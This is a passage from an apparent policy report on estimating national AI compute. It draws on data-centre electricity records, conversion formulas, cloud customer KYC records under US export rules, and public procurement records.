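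The list of sites may be more useful for tracking compute than the total. An analyst could match the sites to grid connection requests and air permits, then replace the assumed utilisation rate with actual consumption wherever a utility discloses it.

### Metered data in Ireland and the EU

Ireland's Central Statistics Office gets electricity consumption data from the company that runs the distribution network, identifies the meters that belong to data centres and adds up their consumption. Data centres' share of metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, when they used about 7 TWh. The office publishes quarterly figures, so a change in growth shows up far sooner than it would in an annual survey.

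Data centres don't have to fill in a form, so non-response isn't a problem. But the statisticians have to identify each data centre, and if an office building has only one meter, they can't separate its server room's electricity use from the rest. The series also leaves out electricity from on-site generators, an omission that could matter more as Irish data centres add gas-fired plants. A meter at the edge of a site measures the combined use of AI servers, other servers and cooling, without showing how much each used.

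The European Union collects more detailed data, but from fewer sites. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power report to a European database every year, except those used only for defence or civil protection. They report their total energy use and the energy used by computing equipment, and the ratio of the two is a measured PUE. They also report their installed IT power, water use, waste heat, and server and storage capacity.

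The server figure relies on a benchmark for general-purpose servers and doesn't count accelerators, so two sites with the same score could have very different amounts of AI hardware. Installed IT power is probably the better starting point for measuring compute. Researchers can see only aggregated data, because EU rules keep individual sites' reports confidential.

Coverage is the bigger problem. In the EU's first round of reporting, for 2023, about 770 data centres reported, roughly a third of those thought to be in scope. Multiplying their electricity use by three to estimate the total would assume that the missing sites resemble the ones that reported. The estimate would be too high if large operators were more likely to report, and could be far too low if several of the largest did not. EIA will face the same problem if companies can ignore Form EIA-872, and the EU's experience suggests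 that a legal duty to report won't be enough without enforcement.

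## Converting electricity into a number of accelerators

An analyst who knows how much power a data centre can draw, or how much electricity it used last year, can estimate how many accelerators it contains. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are uncertain. For example, 100 MW of IT capacity, fully used, could run about 33,000 of Nvidia's newest chips or 72,000 H100s. A data centre with the same capacity that is used to store email would contain no accelerators.

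### The two formulas

If a record gives capacity, the number of accelerators $N$ is:

$$N = \frac{C \times a \times f}{w}$$

$C$ is IT capacity in kilowatts (kW). The AI share, $a$, is the fraction of that capacity meant for AI equipment, and the fill rate, $f$, is the fraction that has equipment installed and switched on. The power per accelerator, $w$, includes the accelerator's share of the power used by the rest of the server and the network.

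If a record gives annual electricity use, the formula is:

$$N = \frac{E \times a}{8{,}760 \times \text{PUE} \times u \times w}$$

$E$ is electricity in kilowatt-hours, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and $u$ is the average load factor, the average power draw as a fraction of the installed equipment's full power. The formula omits the fill rate because empty racks use almost no electricity. Here $a$ is AI's share of the electricity, which will be higher than its share of capacity if AI servers run closer to full power than other servers.

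A grid connection request usually covers the whole facility, so the analyst first has to subtract cooling and other loads. Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for other operators. A 100 MW connection would then support 83 MW or 71 MW of computing equipment. These figures may be too high, since developers often request spare capacity.

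### Power per accelerator

For example, Lenovo lists a design power of 135 kW per rack and a peak of up to 155 kW for its version of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a current system. Dividing 135 kW by the rack's 72 accelerators gives 1.88 kW each. Epoch AI adds 14% for IT equipment outside the AI servers, which raises the figure to 2.14 kW.

Company announcements offer a rough check on this conversion. Nscale (2025), a British data-centre developer, gave figures for a site in Loughton, near London. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025) covers a larger site. IREN, a Bitcoin miner that moved into AI, told investors how many chips its projects in Childress, Texas, could support. Nscale (2026) plans to install Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, in Portugal.

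| Site | Chip | Capacity | Accelerators | kW per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loughton | GB300 | 50 MW | 23,040 | 2.2 |
| Nscale, Texas | GB300 | Up to 240 MW | About 104,000 | 2.3 |
| Childress, first two phases | GB300 | 100 MW | Over 38,000 | 2.6 |
| Sines, Portugal | Rubin | 200 MW | Over 66,000 | 3.0 |

These are plans, and some of the capacities may include cooling, which would make the last column too high. A range of 1.9 to 2.6 kW for the GB300 seems reasonable. The low end allows for operators who run chips below full power.

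Other chip generations need their own values. Hashrate Index puts a 72-chip Rubin rack at about 190 or 230 kW, depending on its power setting, so each chip needs at least 3.0 kW with the 14% added. The best figure for the H100 comes from Meta's *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, in which Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) calculated that 108,000 H100s would fit in a 150 MW data centre, or 1.39 kW per chip.

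### A 100 MW site

Suppose a cloud company has a site with 100 MW of IT capacity, and the analyst doesn't know how much of it is for AI. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of all US data-centre electricity in 2030. Since that total includes cooling, AI servers' share of IT electricity would be about 75%. The example uses this as the AI share. It uses a fill rate of 90%, because Ardestani and colleagues found that uneven placement of racks can leave up to 10% of a finished site's power unused. If the chips are GB300s:

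$$N = \frac{100{,}000 \times 0.75 \times 0.9}{2.14} \approx 31{,}500$$

Now suppose the utility reports that the site used 632 million kilowatt-hours in a year. With a PUE of 1.145, which is Smith and colleagues' average for AI facilities in 2024, and a load factor of 70%:

$$N = \frac{632{,}000{,}000 \times 0.75}{8{,}760 \times 1.145 \times 0.7 \times 2.14} \approx 31{,}500$$

The results match because the electricity figure was chosen to fit the capacity example, so the match isn't evidence for either formula. At a real site, a large gap would mean at least one input was wrong.

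The count changes a lot with the chip:

| Chip | kW per accelerator | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.39 | 48,600 | 48,600 |
| GB300 | 2.14 | 31,500 | 80,000 |
| Rubin | 3.0 | 22,500 | Roughly 130,000 |

NVIDIA lists 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for a whole GB300 rack. Epoch AI halves this kind of figure because NVIDIA's headline numbers usually count a shortcut that most work can't use. Doing the same here gives about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. The Rubin figure is rougher because it assumes that Rubin's lead over the GB300 in 4-bit training speed also holds at 8 bits.

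The site would have 54% more chips with H100s than with GB300s, but 39% less performance. Meta's planning figures show the same pattern. In the 150 MW data centre, 86,000 GB200s (an earlier Blackwell model) would deliver 1.9 times the performance of 108,000 H100s.

Many sites contain several generations of accelerator. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents across four models of TPU, on 237 MW of IT power. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW in late 2028. Scaling up today's compute in proportion to power would give a forecast of only about 330,000.

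### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Values tried | Accelerators | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip generation | Rubin, GB300, H100 | 22,500 to 48,600 | 2.2 |
| AI share | 50%, 75%, 100% | 21,000 to 42,100 | 2.0 |
| Load factor (energy formula) | 46%, 70%, 80% | 27,600 to 48,000 | 1.7 |
| Fill rate (capacity formula) | 60%, 90%, 100% | 21,000 to 35,000 | 1.7 |
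| Power per GB300 | 1.9, 2.14, 2.6 kW | 26,000 to 35,500 | 1.4 |
| PUE (energy formula) | 1.09, 1.145, 1.44 | 25,100 to 33,100 | 1.3 |

Chip generation and AI share affect the accelerator count most. Generation affects performance even more, with the highest value about 2.7 times the lowest. But the ranges for AI share and fill rate are judgements, and at a newly opened building the fill rate could easily be the largest source of error.

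The load factor is also disputed. Epoch AI puts the average draw of AI data centres at 60–80% of capacity. The model by Smith and colleagues implies about 84% of rated power for training servers and 36% for inference servers, if a fully busy server draws its rated power. They expect training to account for only about 20% of AI server power in 2030, which gives the 46% in the table. Uptime Institute, a data-centre research and certification company, calls the split between training and inference perhaps the biggest uncertainty in forecasts of generative AI's energy use, and expects training to dominate for longer than people thought. If it's right, load factors are higher and a given amount of electricity implies fewer chips.

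With both records, the example site's fill rate can be narrowed from 60–100% to 75–100%, provided the PUE is about right. The electricity record implies that the site uses 63 MW of IT power on average. If its load factor is at most 84%, it must have at least 75 MW of equipment installed, which is 75% of its 100 MW capacity. Its load factor must also be at least 63%, because otherwise the installed equipment would exceed that capacity.

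To get an overall range, the analyst could set every input to its worst value. For GB300s, the capacity formula then gives 11,500 to 52,600 accelerators. It is unlikely that every input would be wrong in the same direction, though. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

$$\ln R = \sqrt{\sum_i (\ln r_i)^2}$$

For each input $i$, $r_i$ is the factor by which the count changes when that input moves from its central value to one end of its range. $R$ is the combined factor, which the analyst calculates separately for the low and high ends. The result is 17,000 to 44,000 accelerators if the chips are known to be GB300s, and 16,000 to 54,000 if they could be any of the three generations. The errors may not be fully independent, because a half-filled building is more likely to be new and to contain new chips.

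### A check against a Meta data centre

The Meta data centre is a good test because its engineers published both its power (150 MW) and its chip count (about 83,000 GB200s). The 150 MW appears to be IT power, since the site has 60 main switchboards and Meta has historically planned for 2.5 MW of IT power on each.

NVIDIA's *Hardware* puts a standard GB200 rack at about 120 kW, while Supermicro, a server maker, gives 125 to 135 kW. After adding 14% for other IT equipment, the capacity formula gives:

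| Rack power | kW per accelerator | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | 1.90 | 78,900 | −5% |
| 125 kW | 1.98 | 75,800 | −9% |
| 135 kW | 2.14 | 70,200 | −15% |

The estimates are close, but all of them are too low. The main reason is probably that Meta planned to run each chip at 960 watts instead of the maximum 1,200 so that it could fit more chips, because a larger number of slightly slower chips gave more total performance. At 1,200 watts, Meta's plan had room for 74,000 chips, which is within the range of the estimates. An outside analyst would rarely know about a setting like this. Lowering the power limit affects total performance less than the chip count, because each chip also does less work.

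This was an easy test because the site is full, does AI work and uses a known chip. It mainly checks the figure for power per accelerator. An analyst who assumed the site used H100s would have estimated 108,000 chips, 30% too many, and underestimated the site's performance by almost half.

### Records that narrow the range

Applications for building and air-quality permits can include blueprints and equipment lists that help establish a site's capacity. A permit for Google's Omaha site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute through the cooling towers, which is about 212 MW of cooling by standard conversions. Epoch AI got 210.5 MW by measuring the fans in satellite images. The IT power is somewhat lower, because the towers also remove heat from lighting and power equipment.

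Permits for extensive liquid cooling suggest a recent generation of chips, because liquid removes about 90% of the heat from a GB300 rack. But air-cooled buildings can also hold recent chips. Meta put its GB200s in an air-cooled building by placing cooling racks beside the servers.

**Tax filings.** Many US states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and some agreements with developers are public. If a filing gives the value of the computing equipment, the analyst can divide it by the cost of AI hardware per megawatt of IT power, which Epoch AI estimates at about $26 million for servers and networking. If the 100 MW site claimed an exemption on $1.3 billion of equipment, it would have enough AI hardware for about 50 MW, compared with 67.5 MW in the central case. The filing could cover several years of purchases, including replacements, so the analyst needs to know which years it covers.

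**Installation dates.** A data hall filled in 2026 probably contains few H100s. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), by January 2026 the B300 provided most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%. The chips installed later in the year are harder to infer because some could be Rubins, which Nvidia reports are already running at several cloud companies.

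**Metered load.** Unlike an annual total, monthly peak demand shows how quickly a site is filling up. If the peak rises in steps of about 50 MW, the operator is probably switching on one hall or building at a time.

More frequent readings could show what the chips are doing, since large training runs make thousands of chips start and pause together, causing power use to rise and fall sharply. But NVIDIA has built power smoothing into the GB300 to reduce these swings, and Meta does something similar with software that gives idle chips pointless calculations, which can draw up to 800 watts per chip. A steady load therefore doesn't rule out training, and high electricity use doesn't prove that the chips are doing useful work.

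If EIA's proposed annual survey asked for the rated power of installed AI servers, that figure would replace both the AI share and the fill rate in the calculation. If operators also named the chip model, the estimate for the example site would narrow to between 26,000 and 35,500 accelerators. The form should specify where operators should measure electricity use, because Ardestani and colleagues found that readings from the servers' own power supplies were consistently too high.

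Analysts disagree about how much weight to give published chip counts. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) estimates power at AI sites from nine kinds of evidence and uses chip counts only when evidence it ranks higher, including floor space, is missing. Epoch AI gives chip counts more weight than its cooling model. Counts of installed chips probably deserve more weight than floor space, but many published counts are of planned chips.

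### Where the method fails

Cryptocurrency mines can use as much power as AI data centres without containing any accelerators, and some companies run both. IREN has been converting its site in Prince George, Canada, from Bitcoin mining to AI. The site's power capacity might hardly change as the number of accelerators rises from zero. Equipment purchases or building permits for the conversion would be better evidence than the electricity record.

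Ordinary cloud sites cause a similar problem. Applying the 75% AI share to a site that mostly hosts websites would overstate its accelerator count by tens of thousands. An average share works better for a national total, because overestimates at some sites can offset underestimates at others. An estimate for a single site needs evidence about that site. The building's appearance isn't always enough, since a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

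The capacity formula can overestimate the number of accelerators several times over when a building is only partly filled. The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026) reports that IREN had delivered 50 MW of a planned 200 MW at Childress by August. Using the full 200 MW would give about 93,000 GB300s, but the delivered 50 MW has room for only about 23,000. The energy formula is more accurate here, but an annual total is still misleading if the equipment ran for only part of the year. If 50 MW of equipment started up in October, the analyst should divide by the hours since then, not by the 8,760 hours in a full year.

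Chips that are waiting for power don't appear in the energy formula. Such chips may be common, because Meta's engineers consider electricity a tighter constraint than the supply of chips. Import records would include them, so an estimate from imports should be higher than one from electricity even when both are accurate.

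## Finding who uses the compute from cloud customer records

Customs and electricity records can help an analyst estimate how many accelerators a data centre contains, but they don't show who rents them. Neither would show that Anthropic now rents Colossus 1, for example. A cloud provider knows who its customers are because it has to bill them, but most of that information stays with the provider. The US rules under which the government receives some of it cover only a small part of the market.

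### What a provider knows

A provider's account record gives the customer's name, billing address and payment method. It becomes a know-your-customer (KYC) record when the provider also verifies those details and finds out who owns the customer. Separate usage records show which chips the customer rented, how many, in which data centre and for how long.

An analyst needs to know both a customer's location and who owns it, partly because "location" can mean several things, including where the bill goes and where the chips are. For example, a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company might rent chips in Malaysia, and only an ownership check would connect the rental to China.

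Usage records measure use over time, so they don't translate directly into a stock of chips. The average number of accelerators that a customer rents over a period is:

$$A = \frac{\sum_j n_j h_j}{H}$$

For each rental $j$, $n_j$ is the number of accelerators and $h_j$ is the number of hours. $H$ is the number of hours in the whole period. Suppose a provider with 9,000 accelerators has two customers in a year:

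| Customer | Rental | Peak | Average over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 all year, plus 8,000 for the first three months | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| B | 8,000 for the other nine months | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | | 17,000 | 9,000 |

Adding up the peaks counts 8,000 accelerators twice. The averages add up to the true stock here only because the provider rented out every chip all year. If customer B had never signed up, the average would be 3,000, even though the stock would still be 9,000. Chip-hours therefore give a minimum for the installed stock, and they don't show whether customers kept the chips busy.

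### Who holds the records

The US government has no general collection of cloud customer records. It can use disclosure laws to demand particular records from a provider, but it routinely receives only those that come through export licensing.

| Record | Holder | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account or KYC record | Provider | Customer's identity, sometimes its owner | Amount of compute |
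| Usage and billing record | Provider | Chips, hours and data centre | The customer's own customers |
| List of remote end users (January 2026 rule) | BIS | Names of intended users tied to eight countries | Amount and duration |
| Licence application for a data centre (November 2026 rule) | BIS | Chips going to a site that serves certain foreign companies | Chip-hours per customer |

Many companies use AI without renting any chips, so their use can't be seen in cloud customer records. If a bank pays an AI developer to answer queries with the developer's model, the cloud provider's customer is the developer, and the bank doesn't appear in the provider's records.

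### Proposals for a KYC rule

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for KYC in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They took the idea from banks, which must verify their customers' identities. Under their plan, the US government would set a compute threshold and adjust it over time. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report the high-risk ones. Egan and Heim said this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, since a provider can limit how much a customer rents or cut it off at any time.

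The plan was designed to spot dangerous projects and would produce poor statistics, because officials would receive reports on only a few unusual customers and providers would keep the records needed to calculate a total.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, proposed a larger role for cloud providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Providers would secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and act against violations. Its most useful claim for measurement is that providers can often distinguish large-scale training from inference, and estimate how much compute a job used, without reading the customer's code or data.

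The compute is simple to estimate. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days and gets 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the job performs about 10²⁵ operations. The 40% is the uncertain part, because a bill shows the hours rented but not how efficiently the customer used the chips.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep the records for two years after an account closed. They would also have had to report transactions in which a foreign customer might train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Those reports would have included the estimated number of operations in the training run and its expected start and end dates.

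The reports would have been rare, because the 2023 executive order that called for them used an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the customer with 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months to reach. The identity records would have covered far more customers, but providers would have kept those records themselves.

The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule, so an analyst can't expect any data from it now. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. That didn't cancel the 2021 order behind the identity checks, so Commerce could perhaps revive that part.

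Export controls left the same gap for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad without a licence, even if it would have needed one to buy them. In May 2026, BIS (2026) was still telling legitimate data-centre operators that its guidance didn't require them to stop using chips they already had.

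### The January 2026 lists of remote users

The January rule on H200-class chips made some customer information part of a licence application. If a company in China or Macau will receive the chips and rent them out, the exporter has to give BIS a list of certain intended remote users. The list covers users located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, and users whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

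The exporter must also submit a description of how the recipient checks its customers (its KYC procedures). The description contains no customer records.

The lists could help an analyst connect a shipment to the companies expected to use it, but it would be hard to estimate from them how many chips each company will use. Suppose an application covers 10,000 H200s and names 40 remote users. One of them might rent 9,000 chips while the others share the rest, or all 40 might rent equal amounts. Under the rule, exporters list intended users, so some of those listed may never become customers, and unlisted companies may sign up later.

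### The 12,000,000 TPP threshold

The November rule also covers data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's name for AI, describes the aim as stopping companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting from third countries.

A new provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the site will provide "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP. For an H100 and a B300, a current chip, that is:

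$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{54{,}000} \approx 222.2$$

A data centre crosses the threshold with 758 H100s or 223 B300s. The B300s would fill about three racks and, at 2.14 kW each, need about half a megawatt, which is half the minimum size for EIA's proposed survey of US data centres. The threshold is about a twentieth of the 253 million TPP at which the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required reports on large orders.

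The threshold is stricter for newer chips because TPP counts the B300's speed at 4-bit arithmetic. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, and by that measure 223 B300s equal about 560 H100s. A site above the threshold may therefore have fewer than 758 H100-equivalents.

TPP also measures how fast the chips are, not how long a customer rents them. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year (6.1 million chip-hours) stays below the threshold, while one that rents 1,400 for a week (235,000 chip-hours) exceeds it.

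### Linked data centres

Splitting a customer's compute across several buildings may not keep a provider below the threshold, because the rule adds up the compute at "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so the buildings don't have to be close together.

Suppose a provider rents 300 H100s to Chinese companies at each of three sites. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, well under the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the licence requirement applies. An analyst would have to know how the sites' networks operate to tell whether it applies, and customs entries and grid connection requests would not show that.

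How the rule treats several small customers is less clear. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to access at a data centre by covered companies, which suggests adding their compute together. Wiley refers to compute provided to "an entity", which could mean counting each customer separately. Ten Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would together be over the limit on the first reading, but each would be far below it on the second. The threshold could also change, since BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

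### What the new licences could show

The licence requirement applies to chips sent to a data centre, so a licence can list many more chips than covered companies rent. If a Malaysian site orders 20,000 B300s and plans to rent 5,000 to a Chinese company, the application could cover all 20,000. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves covered companies from the rest. If they do, the licensed quantity should be closer to the rented quantity, but changes in the licensed quantity over time would then partly reflect how operators organise their sites.

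The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts renting to Chinese companies after it receives its chips, the owner or operator may need a licence even if it wasn't involved in the original sale. An analyst could use these licence applications to update older export records, which show only the use the exporter expected.

Data centres that were already providing significant compute to covered companies have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Applications filed by then could give BIS its first broad picture of Chinese companies' rentals at data centres outside China.

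It would still be incomplete, because some operators may drop these customers or reduce their rentals instead of applying for a licence. Others may worry about admitting to past business, because the rule includes statements that Morrison Foerster calls contestable about the legality of earlier deployments. Smaller rentals need no licence under this provision.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are also exempt. If a Chinese social media company split its chips about evenly between recommendations and other AI, as outside estimates suggest Meta did in mid-2025, about half of its compute might fall outside the licence requirement.

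### What a national total would miss

Records of foreign customers leave the largest gaps when an analyst uses them to measure all AI compute in a country. Suppose a country hosts 1,000,000 H100s, and each provider must report every foreign customer that rents at least 758 H100s from it. The figures below are illustrative.

| Use | Accelerators | In the reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' own work | 450,000 | No |
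| Domestic customers | 400,000 | No |
| Foreign customers of domestic resellers | 50,000 | No |
| Foreign customers with fewer than 758 at each provider | 30,000 | No |
| Other foreign customers | 70,000 | Yes |

The reports cover 7% of the accelerators. Current US rules would be even less useful for estimating total US compute. BIS describes the November restrictions as applying to overseas data centres, so they seem not to cover a company that buys chips in the United States and rents them out from a US site, even if the customer is Chinese.

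Extending the reports to domestic customers would add 400,000 accelerators and raise coverage to 47%. Providers already have the records, so the obstacle is mostly legal. Companies that use their own chips are harder to track because there is no customer and often no bill. Google and Meta presumably keep internal records of which teams use their accelerators, but the government would need a survey to get them.

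Resellers can make the total too low or too high. In the table, a provider rents 50,000 accelerators to domestic resellers, so its records list no foreign customers, even if the resellers have some. If the resellers also reported, an analyst who added their figures to the provider's would count the same chips twice. It is probably best to take the number of chips from the company that owns them and use reseller records only to identify the final customer. The November rule should help because it covers indirect access and requires data centres to check who owns or controls their customers. However, a data centre may know little about a customer three contracts away.

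Customers can also split their rentals among providers. A company that rents 400 H100s from each of three providers has 1,200 in total, or 19 million TPP, but each provider sees only 6.3 million. The three providers' sites probably don't count as linked under the rule. To find the company, an analyst would need all three sets of records and a common identifier, since matching on names alone would miss subsidiaries. One such identifier is the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier, which many financial firms use.

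### Privacy and trade objections

A record of who rents how much compute can reveal a company's plans. A competitor might infer from a startup's sudden rental of 10,000 accelerators that it is about to train a new model. A leak of identity documents would also harm individual customers.

Egan and Heim's answer was to limit the scheme to the largest users. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $13 million, so a threshold near that level would affect few individuals. This answer is weaker for the 2024 proposal, which had no such threshold for identity checks. Providers would probably have had to ask every customer some questions to find out which ones were foreign.

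Heim and colleagues' point about billing data helps answer fears that the government would read customers' code, since estimating compute requires only chips and hours. It does less to protect a startup's plans, which those figures reveal. Providers could instead report totals by chip model and customer's country, without names. That would protect customers better but make resellers and divided rentals much harder to find. A coded identifier for each large customer seems like a reasonable compromise, provided that only the statistical office can match the codes to names.

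The trade objection is that customers will leave American cloud companies for foreign ones that ask fewer questions. This was a serious problem for the 2024 proposal, which applied to US providers and their resellers. The November rule avoids much of this problem because it depends on which chips a provider uses, so a Malaysian provider that uses Nvidia hardware faces the same licence requirement as an American one. Customers could still move to providers that use Chinese chips, and their compute would then disappear from US records.

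Other governments may also dislike a system that gives the US government information about their companies' customers. BIS says it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion. Such threats might improve compliance, but they also give companies and governments a reason to conceal rentals. Some US bank customers similarly split their deposits because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. An analyst who sees many rentals just below 758 H100s should suspect the same behaviour, and shouldn't take a fall in reported use as evidence that actual use has fallen.

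## Counting public purchases from procurement records

Governments usually have to advertise what they want to buy, while companies have reasons to hide how much compute they rent. A public tender can list the chip, the quantity and the delivery date, details that customs and electricity records rarely include. The main weakness of procurement records is incomplete coverage, because public bodies own a small share of AI compute and some of the biggest public projects never go through an ordinary tender.

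### What each record contains

A large purchase usually produces several records, and the chip count is most likely to be in the tender documents.

| Record | Chip model and quantity | Other useful details |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sometimes, in the title or summary | Buyer, category code, deadline |
| Tender documents | Often, but sometimes only a minimum performance | Delivery schedule, acceptance tests |
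| Award | Rarely | Supplier, price, date |
| Contract change | Rarely | Extra orders, delays, cancellations |
| Payment | No | A sign that work has begun or goods have arrived |

US award records give little detail about hardware. According to the Federal Procurement Data System, its contract records contain no line items, deliverables or statements of work. Finding out what an agency bought under a contract usually requires a freedom-of-information request. Each award also has a short description, but *About the Data* (2025), the guide to the federal spending site USAspending.gov, warns that some descriptions consist of administrative codes or contain no meaningful information.

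The public search for these records moved to SAM.gov in July 2025, and the old FPDS search closed in February 2026, according to the General Services Administration bulletin *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026). SAM.gov also holds tender notices and subcontract reports, but it requires an account. USAspending.gov is open without one, and most contracts appear there within five days, though defence contracts take 90 days longer.

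In the European Union, Tenders Electronic Daily (TED) carries notices for public contracts above certain values, roughly €140,000 for a central government body buying goods. Each notice has a category code, with separate codes for supercomputers and servers. The award notice normally gives the winner and the price. Smaller purchases appear only on national portals, which often hold the tender documents for larger ones too.

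### From search results to a chip count

Searching by category code alone misses accelerators bought as part of other purchases. In late 2022 a Chinese signals intelligence unit awarded a 2.56 million yuan construction contract that included four Nvidia workstations, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. WireScreen, a corporate-data company, found in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that Chinese military units have also asked for Nvidia chips inside Chinese-brand servers. An analyst should therefore search the full text for chip models, server names and general terms such as "GPU", in the buyer's language.

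The next step is to match each notice to its award, because adding up notices can overstate purchases. If a university seeks 100 accelerators, cancels the tender because nobody bids, seeks 100 again and buys 80, the notices add up to 200.

Framework agreements cause a similar problem. They set the terms for later orders and often a maximum value. US agencies have to report a framework even if they haven't committed any money to it, so the analyst should add up the orders and ignore the maximum. Agencies must also report every change to a contract, whatever its value, and some changes reduce the order.

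Chips that a government rents belong to someone else, so adding them to the national stock could count them twice. WireScreen found that the Chinese military's logistics force had awarded a framework agreement worth about $2.8 million for GPU time from Paratera, a cloud company. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 1.4 million chip-hours, or about 160 accelerators for a year. Some requests can't be converted into a number of chips. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe one for 10 million "core hours" on a system with Nvidia V100s or A100s. Core-hours usually measure time on ordinary processors, and the request doesn't list the number of GPUs that would come with them.

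If a record gives only a price, the analyst can estimate the number of chips from it, as with an import value. The largest contract WireScreen describes is worth about $55 million, for a 474-node cluster at China's National University of Defense Technology. At $27,000 per H200, that would buy about 2,000 accelerators, or roughly four per node. The true number would be lower if much of the money went to networking and storage, and higher if the chips were cheaper.

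The same price of $27,000 per accelerator produces a large undercount for JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany. EuroHPC, the EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with member states, signed a contract for it in October 2023 worth about €273 million, or roughly $290 million at the time. That converts to fewer than 11,000 accelerators, but JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s, each of which pairs an H100-class GPU with a CPU. The contract cost about €11,400 per accelerator, including everything else in the system. Large public buyers can evidently get prices far below the market reference, so other supercomputer contracts are a better guide to such purchases.

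JUPITER also shows why the analyst should date capacity by delivery. It officially opened in September 2025, almost two years after the contract was signed in October 2023. Counting its chips from the signing date would have added them to the stock far too early, while the stock was growing several-fold.

### India: approved, installed and "onboarded"

India's government runs the IndiaAI Mission to give startups and researchers cheap access to GPUs. The programme invited cloud companies to join an approved list and offer AI computing to eligible users, according to a written answer in the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025). The chips are in India, so they belong in the national stock, but private companies, rather than the government, buy and own most of them.

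The published totals refer to different stages:

| Stage | GPUs and similar chips |
|---|---|
| Original target | 10,000 |
| Approved in the first two rounds | 34,333 |
| Installed during 2025 | Over 17,300 |
| First two rounds plus the third | About 38,183 |
| "Onboarded" by March 2026 | 38,231 |

The figure of over 17,000 installed GPUs comes from Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* and is half of what the government had approved by then. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that two of the ten selected providers had not yet installed any.

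However, ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*, from India's institute of chartered accountants, describes more than 38,000 chips as "deployed". That total is the 34,333 from the first two rounds plus about 3,850 from the third, which was still to come. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports that a minister gave parliament the "onboarded" figure of 38,231. This is only 48 higher, so it probably counts what providers have committed to supply, although they may have installed many more by March 2026. The programme's portal at one point showed 21,986 chips assigned to AI work, which is a better minimum for the number in operation.

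These totals also mix very different chips. The third round included 1,050 Google TPUs. One provider, E2E Networks, told Inc42 that it had committed 700 H100s, 256 H200s and 100 each of the A100, L40S and L4. Those 1,256 GPUs equal a little over 1,000 H100s in peak 8-bit speed. Calculating this for the whole programme would require a similar breakdown from every provider.

### Argonne: 100,000 GPUs without a clear contract

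In October 2025 the US government announced two Nvidia systems, Solstice and Equinox, for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The Department of Energy's announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, lists 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for Solstice and 10,000 for Equinox. Work on Equinox was to start immediately, with delivery in 2026. The plans for Solstice were much less definite, and Lockwood, who keeps notes on supercomputers, found it unclear who would pay for it or where it would go.

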